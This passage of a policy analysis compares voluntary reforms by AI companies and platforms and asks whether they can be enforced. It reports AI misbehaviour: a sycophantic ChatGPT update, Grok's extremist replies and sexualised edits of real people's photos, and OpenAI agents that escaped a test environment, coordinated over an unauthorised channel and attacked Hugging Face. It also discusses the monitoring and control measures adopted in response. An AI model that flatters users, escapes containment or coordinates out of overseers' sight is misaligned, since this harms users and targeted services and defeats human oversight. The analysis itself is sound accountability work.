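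The American Chemistry Council made third-party certification compulsory for members of its Responsible Care programme in 2005, which allowed researchers to test its effects. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but neither supports the claim that certification transformed the programme. The association still uses the phrase "Don't just take our word for it" in its *Responsible Care Overview* to present the audits as a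 reason to trust its members.

The FTC orders give the defenders better evidence. The first orders against Facebook and Twitter made later penalties possible and led to stricter second orders. Facebook's first order also helped shareholders sue its directors.

But the first orders already allowed the FTC to seek penalties. It used that power against Google 17 months after their settlement was announced, against Facebook after seven years and against Twitter after eleven. The delay harmed the many millions of users whose data Facebook and Twitter mishandled in the meantime. In Facebook's case, the change came after journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee exposed what had happened. There is little sign that the privacy programme gradually became stricter from within.

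A weak reform can also delay a stronger one. Facebook could show the FTC favourable reports from PwC, much as employers in Lauren Edelman's account could point to their anti-discrimination offices in court. The Environmental Protection Agency's programme suggests that this isn't inevitable. Its regulators relaxed their scrutiny only of facilities with clean records, and those were also the facilities that improved.

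The orders therefore support a narrower version of the argument, that a symbolic reform can become a real constraint if it already contains a legal power and someone outside the company gives the regulator a reason to use it. Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, had no such power. A reform that has gained strength can also lose it. Courts have delayed the FTC's attempt to tighten Meta's order since 2023, and if the FTC grants X's petition, an order that took two rounds to build will end more than fifteen years early.

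## What AI companies promised after incidents, and what they did (2018 to 2026)

X can't legally abandon its privacy duties unless the FTC or a court releases it. AI companies can drop most of their post-incident commitments much more easily. These are public promises to change a product, a process or the company's governance after a specific failure or scandal. The company words the promise, sets any deadline and reports on its own progress. The FTC can act if a promise deceived consumers, but usually not just because the company later changed its mind.

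The table sorts the main promises by their status in December 2026. "Kept" means only that the company did what it promised, which may not have made anyone safer.

| Incident | Promise | Deadline | Outside enforcer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's work on Project Maven, 2018 | Not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | None | None | Dropped in 2025 |
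| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Release former staff from promises not to criticise the company | None | None | Kept |
| Resignations of OpenAI safety researchers, 2024 | A board committee to review safety | 90 days for its first review | Two attorneys general, from 2025 | Kept |
| Flattering version of ChatGPT, 2025 | Block launches over bad model behaviour | None | None | Impossible to check |
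| Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, 2025 | Parental controls in ChatGPT | One month | None | Kept |
| Lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots, 2024–2025 | End open-ended chat for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | None | Kept |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Publish Grok's instructions | None | None | Partly kept |
| The same | Review every change to the instructions and monitor replies day and night | None | None | Impossible to check, but Grok failed again in July |
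| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Stop Grok undressing real people in photos | Immediate | None for the promise itself | Partly kept |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | Better referrals to police and detection of banned users | None | None | Mostly impossible to check |
| OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Publish a technical report | "Coming weeks" | None | Kept |
| The same | Monitor models more closely during training | None | None | Impossible to check so far |

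Most of the promises that companies kept were to take a single step that outsiders could see. Promises about a company's internal work are much harder to judge. Promises with deadlines were also kept more often, but a company may set a deadline only when the work is nearly finished.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, the company's contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms, and weapons and other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics). In 2019 Google named a council of outside advisers but cancelled it after nine days, so only Google decided what the pledge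 meant.

Google may have lost some business because of the pledge. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The new principles instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). In a blog post explaining the change, Google argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (quoted in Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President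 Trump's inauguration. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the change a broken promise.

Google's argument about democracies deserves some weight, since other countries' armies were adopting AI whether or not Google helped its own. But it doesn't explain why Google also had to drop its limit on surveillance. The commercial case had also become stronger. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The pledge lasted more than six years, longer than many voluntary reforms, until Google removed it from its website.

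### OpenAI's exit agreements and safety committee

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from the promise, unless the promise was mutual, and removed it from its standard exit papers. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares.

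OpenAI appears to have kept this promise. Former employees have criticised the company by name many times since, starting with an open letter that June about the right to warn the public of AI risks, and none is publicly known to have lost shares for it. Each person the promise protected had a letter from the company as evidence and good reason to publicise a breach.

The same month, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful AI resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. On 28 May it announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, which included Altman and had 90 days to review the company's practices. In September OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted. Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became chair, and the committee gained the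 power to delay the release of a model.

OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, could still abolish the committee whenever it liked. That changed when it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which can pursue both profit and a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and both demanded concessions. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety matters, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

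The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to a San Francisco court and can end only if both sides agree. It also requires yearly public reports on OpenAI's progress towards its mission, and advance notice of any important change to the committee's powers. The attorneys general were able to get these terms because OpenAI needed something from them. The terms turn a voluntary promise into a duty that an outside party can enforce, which is very rare among AI companies.

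Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and that its questions had held up others, according to a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The committee seems to constrain OpenAI, since delaying a model is costly in a competitive market, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

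The review also found weaknesses. The committee's members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed that, within a year of completing its restructuring in late October 2025, a second director would serve only the nonprofit. Ten months after the restructuring, it hadn't named one, although it had added two directors to both boards.

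### The flattering chatbot and the suicide lawsuits

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, such as stopping medication, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The following week, the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. It had launched the update anyway because its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good.

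OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can check the announcements, but not how OpenAI decides whether to launch a model.

OpenAI began publishing measurements of sycophancy. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users compared with GPT-4o. These are the company's own figures, but they are based on replies to real users. Many people missed GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, although it had blamed that model for the problem. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

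By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

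On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them on the 29th. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT wouldn't work and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress. But a *Washington Post* columnist got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up.

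Later changes depended less on parents. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced separate rules for how its models should treat users under 18, as Curry (2025) reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, to apply the stricter rules to teenagers who hadn't given their age. OpenAI says it has since worked with Moonshot, an organisation that tries to prevent online violence, on notifying parents of serious concerns.

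The effect on users in distress is much less certain. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was around 1.2 million people. OpenAI said an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80% less often across several kinds of mental health conversation. That would be a large improvement, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have access to the conversations.

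### Character.AI gives up its youngest users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after long and intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. The company announced new safeguards for minors the same day, including a notice after an hour of use. After families in Texas sued in December, it promised parental controls by the end of March 2025. It delivered a weekly email to parents that listed their child's time on the service and the characters the child had talked to, but not the content of the conversations.

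Character.AI kept these early promises without changing its main product, which let teenagers talk to a companion about anything for as long as they wanted. On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia's lawsuit, the company promised to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and to limit them to two hours a day until then. It carried out the ban on schedule and offered teenagers interactive stories instead.

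The company attributed the decision to news reports and regulators' questions about how such conversations affect teenagers. A month earlier, the FTC had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children, and two senators had just proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors. Character.AI said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it gave up a real but fairly small part of its business. No law yet required it to end minors' chats, but it might well have kept them without the lawsuits and the threat of regulation.

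The ban works only as well as the company can recognise teenagers. Character.AI uses software to estimate users' ages and asks some for proof. It hasn't published an error rate that outsiders could verify, so the number of minors who still chat as adults is unknown. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

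### Three failures of Grok

For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

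xAI published the prompts promptly. But on 8 July, less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained that a software update had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update had also led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. It was live for 16 hours.

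This second failure is good evidence that the May promises were inadequate. Publishing the prompts did help outsiders, because journalists could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI said the main fault was in code outside the model. The public files evidently didn't show everything that shaped Grok's answers, and a review limited to prompts could have missed the change. A team watching day and night should have noticed Grok praising Hitler in much less than 16 hours, so either xAI hadn't set up the monitoring properly or it didn't work.

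The third failure harmed far more people. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photos of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refused illegal requests. On 9 January X limited the public image tool to paying subscribers. Critics saw this as charging for the abuse instead of ending it. On 14 January X promised to stop all users from using Grok to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

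Reuters tested this promise with photos of its own reporters, who told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests soon after the announcement, and for 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. The reporters wrote the requests to test Grok's limits, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers. The promise therefore reduced public humiliation on X, but Grok had not stopped making the images.

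Governments deserve some of the credit for that reduction. By the day X announced the wider restriction, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. The European Commission later opened its own under the DSA.

### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". The company didn't tell the police until after the shooting because, according to Global News, it had not seen "credible or imminent planning".

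Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's staff, and two days later the company sent them a letter. In it O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, promised to:

- keep improving the criteria for telling the police, with the Canadian government's help
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- direct people in distress to local sources of help
- get better at catching banned users who return, since the attacker had opened a second account

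None of the promises had a deadline. The most important change, looser criteria for referral, came before the shooting. OpenAI had decided "several months ago" that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time before the company could tell the police. The scandal therefore can't have caused the change, though it probably made OpenAI less likely to reverse it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the attacker's account. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it without reading the conversations.

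In April, OpenAI publicly set out its approach to violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Six months later, it disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day worldwide. OpenAI claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also didn't state which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges.

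More referrals aren't necessarily better. OpenAI cited the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. A court may find that the referral saved a child's life, but the man denies guilt and spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. To judge the new criteria, the public would need to know how many referrals were unfounded and how many later attackers OpenAI had flagged but not reported.

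OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, which could include such figures. Rijo reports that it has so far committed only to sharing "meaningful findings". That lets OpenAI choose what to count, as Facebook did in its early transparency reports. OpenAI also promised to give all users less detail about past mass attacks and to cut practical information about weapons for under-18s, which Constantin (2026) also describes in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

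### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 involved unreleased OpenAI models. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and some 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also accessed other organisations' systems without permission, though those incidents appear to have been less serious.

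OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Its staff noticed them using the message channel in May but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not necessary. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such missed signs. The company monitored its models' written reasoning, but not in the tests that led to the attack.

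OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also cut more of its test systems off from the internet. Under new monitoring rules, software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert concerns a critical security limit and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

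These steps used a lot of computing power and delayed training. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the pause was the company's first over safety. All of this information comes from OpenAI, but a company in a close race has little reason to invent a delay. So the pause looks like a real constraint, and no regulator had ordered it.

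It is harder to tell which event caused the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI had also announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in another model, Astra. OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, in its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, to reduce the risks of such a model during development, even if it had no plans to release it. It made that promise before anyone knew what keeping it would require, and at least partly followed it.

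Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for the pause but criticises the policy behind it. The framework didn't specify which safeguards a critical model would need, so OpenAI had to work them out after the danger appeared. The company had also said it would review the framework at least once a year, but the version in force in September 2026 was 17 months old. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms a rewrite was under way in August. OpenAI gave no date for finishing it and, according to the coalition, restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

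On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, keeping the promise that was easiest to check. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the evidence of safety before continuing any advanced training run. OpenAI presented this as early guidance and was still working on a formal framework. In November, the company reported that it now monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

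Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which four research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This goes further than PwC's early assessments of Facebook because the groups have their own technical expertise. But OpenAI chose the groups and can end the pilot.

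The new safeguards haven't reassured everyone inside the companies. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of both firms no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. It isn't clear how many employees share these fears, but those who do have seen evidence that isn't available to the public.

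### A baseline from the White House commitments

Companies also make promises when nothing has gone wrong, and these can be roughly compared with the promises they make after incidents. In 2023 and 2024, the Biden administration persuaded 16 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the companies had kept these commitments.

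The researchers split the commitments into 30 points, each taken word for word from the text. For each point, they gave a company 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had the six highest scores.

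Companies scored by far the lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, and others hardly develop models. The study therefore measures what companies disclosed more than what they did. It also can't show whether they would have done the same things without signing. Safety testing, for example, was already common at the leading firms.

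The 53% can't be compared directly with the record after incidents, because Wang and colleagues scored every commitment and the best-known post-incident promises are not a representative sample. But in both records, companies did worst, or were hardest to judge, on work that happens out of public view. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it.

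Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments remained in place. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and laws in California and the EU now cover some of them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet those laws. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain objects that the new document is narrower. For example, it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model with critical abilities, and it mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, but the attack on Hugging Face came from models OpenAI was still testing internally.

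### Regulators and states step in

Until 2025 US authorities had done little to hold AI companies to their safety promises. By late 2026 they were using general consumer protection law, as the FTC had against Google and Facebook fifteen years earlier. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

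The investigation could make old promises legally enforceable. If a company told the public that it monitored its models closely but didn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive and seek a consent order. But this approach also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise of "appropriate" oversight is much harder to prove false than a promise to review every change.

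Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

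The states will have to prove their claims. OpenAI can cite the parental controls and age checks it has added since 2025, which may help its defence but don't address allegations about what ChatGPT did before then. A court could also order the company to produce internal records, which would show whether it ever blocked a launch because of a model's behaviour. Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

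## Writing AI commitments that can be enforced

A company could keep the promise "we will strengthen our safeguards" by blocking one more word. The platform cases suggest eight terms that would make such a promise testable. The table applies them to an imaginary company whose chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to kill themselves or describes suicide methods to them. All the figures are invented.

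| Term | Wording in the enforceable version |
|---|---|
| Baseline | In January 2027 the examiner found harmful replies in 0.8% of conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal planning |
| Measured outcome | The share of those conversations that contain a harmful reply, as defined in a published scoring guide |
| Threshold | Below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Date | 30 June 2027, then every three months and before each major change to the model |
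| Examiner | A firm that the state attorney general picks and the company pays through a central fund; the company can't dismiss it alone |
| Access | All conversation records, with names removed, and the staff and software that handle them |
| Publication | Every result within 30 days, including failed tests; the company may remove only personal data and security details |
| Consequence | After a failed test, the company bars under-18s from the chatbot within 14 days and until it passes, and pays $10 million for each day it is late |

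Several of these terms respond to failures at the platforms. Airbnb's reforms lacked a published baseline, Facebook chose a flattering measure of its work on hate speech, and X dropped its auditor after failing an audit. The central fund is modeled on the one used in the Gujarat experiment.

The company would also have to make the promise to someone who can sue to enforce it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is a useful model because it sends disputes to a court and neither side can end it alone. If the company published the same eight terms only in a blog post, outsiders could check its progress, but the company could delete the post.

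### What 3,000 conversations can show

Suppose the examiner picks 3,000 of the relevant conversations at random and finds no harmful replies. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller if the rate were higher. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after n random trials with no failures.

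Even a low failure rate can mean many harmful conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each showed these signs in one conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200 harmful conversations a week.

The calculation works only if the examiner draws the sample from the complete records, rather than letting the company choose it. If the chatbot fails in 2% of conversations that last over an hour and never in shorter ones, the company could hand over 3,000 short conversations and the examiner would find no failures.

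Finding relevant conversations is also difficult. If 0.15% of conversations contained signs of suicidal planning, the examiner would have to read about 2 million random ones to find 3,000. In practice, software would have to select them, and it might miss the same veiled language that the chatbot misses, so the examiner should also check a random sample of what the software rejected. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful replies, a sample in which they find none supports a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

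A company with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. That chance would rise to 40% if the company could take the test ten times and publish only the best result, so the commitment also covers failed tests.

A test that allows no failures can be unfair to a good company. A company with a true failure rate of 0.03%, well under the 0.1% limit, would pass such a test of 3,000 conversations only 41% of the time. If the examiner read 10,000 conversations and allowed up to four failures, a pass would still support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the same company would pass about 82% of the time. A safe company therefore has a good reason to pay for a larger sample.

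### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leading AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to a much weaker, voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It focuses on independent audits and internal controls but is not legally binding, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates.

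The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of that month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

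These dates are an improvement because outsiders can soon check whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies face no stated penalty for ignoring the findings, so a company could meet every deadline without making its models any safer.

### Who should do the checking?

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have argued for independent oversight of AI since at least December 2025, when Carozza and Nossel published *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. Yoshino and Lemos made the most detailed proposal in July 2026, in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They want oversight bodies to have funding that the company can't take back and members it can't remove without cause. The bodies would explain their decisions publicly. Some decisions would be binding, and the company would have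 to respond publicly to the non-binding ones.

Yoshino and Lemos apply these standards to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. They call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret and that its trustees serve only one-year terms. They also cite Suzanne Nossel's criticism that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude, has no enforcement mechanism. In September, Nossel again drew on her experience at the Board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). On 1 October the Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

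The Oversight Board's members all have an interest in the outcome. Meta has cut the Board's budget, and Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reported that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. But some members are frank about its weaknesses. One founding member, in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), wants the whole industry to pay for oversight, since Meta is still the Board's only funder. The member also thinks an AI oversight body must be able to act before harm occurs, because reviewing individual cases afterwards is too slow.

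The proposal by Yoshino and Lemos is strong on independence and publication, but it sets no measured outcome and no penalty. Meta obeyed its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but rewrote its rules on hateful content without consulting the Board. An AI company could similarly accept rulings on individual chatbot replies while releasing a model the oversight body had never examined.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the creation of Meta's Oversight Board from inside Facebook, asked Yoshino why AI companies would agree to such a body (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*). She said other platforms had considered boards but decided they didn't need them, because their reputations weren't suffering as Meta's was. Yoshino shared her worry and predicted that AI companies would agree only after a larger AI crisis. Klonick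 also asked who would enforce a company's public mission. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but an employee revolt brought him back within days.

Yoshino says other companies refused to join Meta's Board because they saw it as Meta's own, didn't want to give a competitor the credit, and could read its published opinions for free. If he were starting again, he would have many companies pay from the beginning, though he wouldn't want a single body to oversee them all. Unless membership were compulsory, companies could still refuse to pay and read the opinions for free.

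Another group wants outside researchers to work inside the companies. In September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would give evaluators the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and full control over their own reports. Companies could remove sensitive details only through a limited process, and couldn't retaliate over unflattering findings. These conditions would secure much of the independence, access and publication in the table, but they don't specify how safe a model must be or what happens if it isn't.

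Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared this letter with three others and found that all four treated independent oversight as essential. Few people had signed more than one, which he took as a sign of poor coordination. His comparison didn't include the Oversight Board's letter. He also directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of the letters. Agreement on "independent" oversight may hide large differences, since the Initiative's own board includes member companies and passed every company in its published assessments.

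Others mainly seek government action. In one of the letters Pielemeier compared, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help gain time and strengthen oversight. On another Lawfare podcast, Vinh Nguyen argued that independent evaluation also needs people outside both the AI companies and government. The episode covered a regulator that the White House might create, modeled on FINRA. Most US brokerage firms must join FINRA, a private body that can fine or expel them under government supervision.

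Companies couldn't refuse to join a compulsory body of that kind, but it could still become too friendly with the companies that fund it. Government supervision doesn't guarantee quick action either. The FTC took seven years to penalise Facebook under its first order. The best arrangement is probably one in which a regulator appoints specialists to examine the models and acts on what they find.

### Laws that already apply

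Four laws could make parts of an AI company's commitment binding. The table gives their status in December 2026.

| Law | Status | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
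| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| DSA, for ChatGPT | Extra duties apply by the end of December 2026 | Assess and reduce risks to the public; have a yearly outside audit | 6% of worldwide turnover |

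SB 53 comes closest to enforcing a company's own promises, because California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. But the developer still writes the framework, much as Facebook once defined the privacy programme that PwC tested. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it wouldn't cover the promise about suicidal users.

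Legislators weakened California's AI safety law after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), shows that more than a year after the law passed, California still had to make important choices about how to implement it.

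SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One likely reason is that the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. New York's law takes a similar approach. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

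Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is more specific than the Act. Signatories agree to let independent evaluators test their most powerful models in most cases, and to define in advance the level of risk they will accept, though they set that level themselves.

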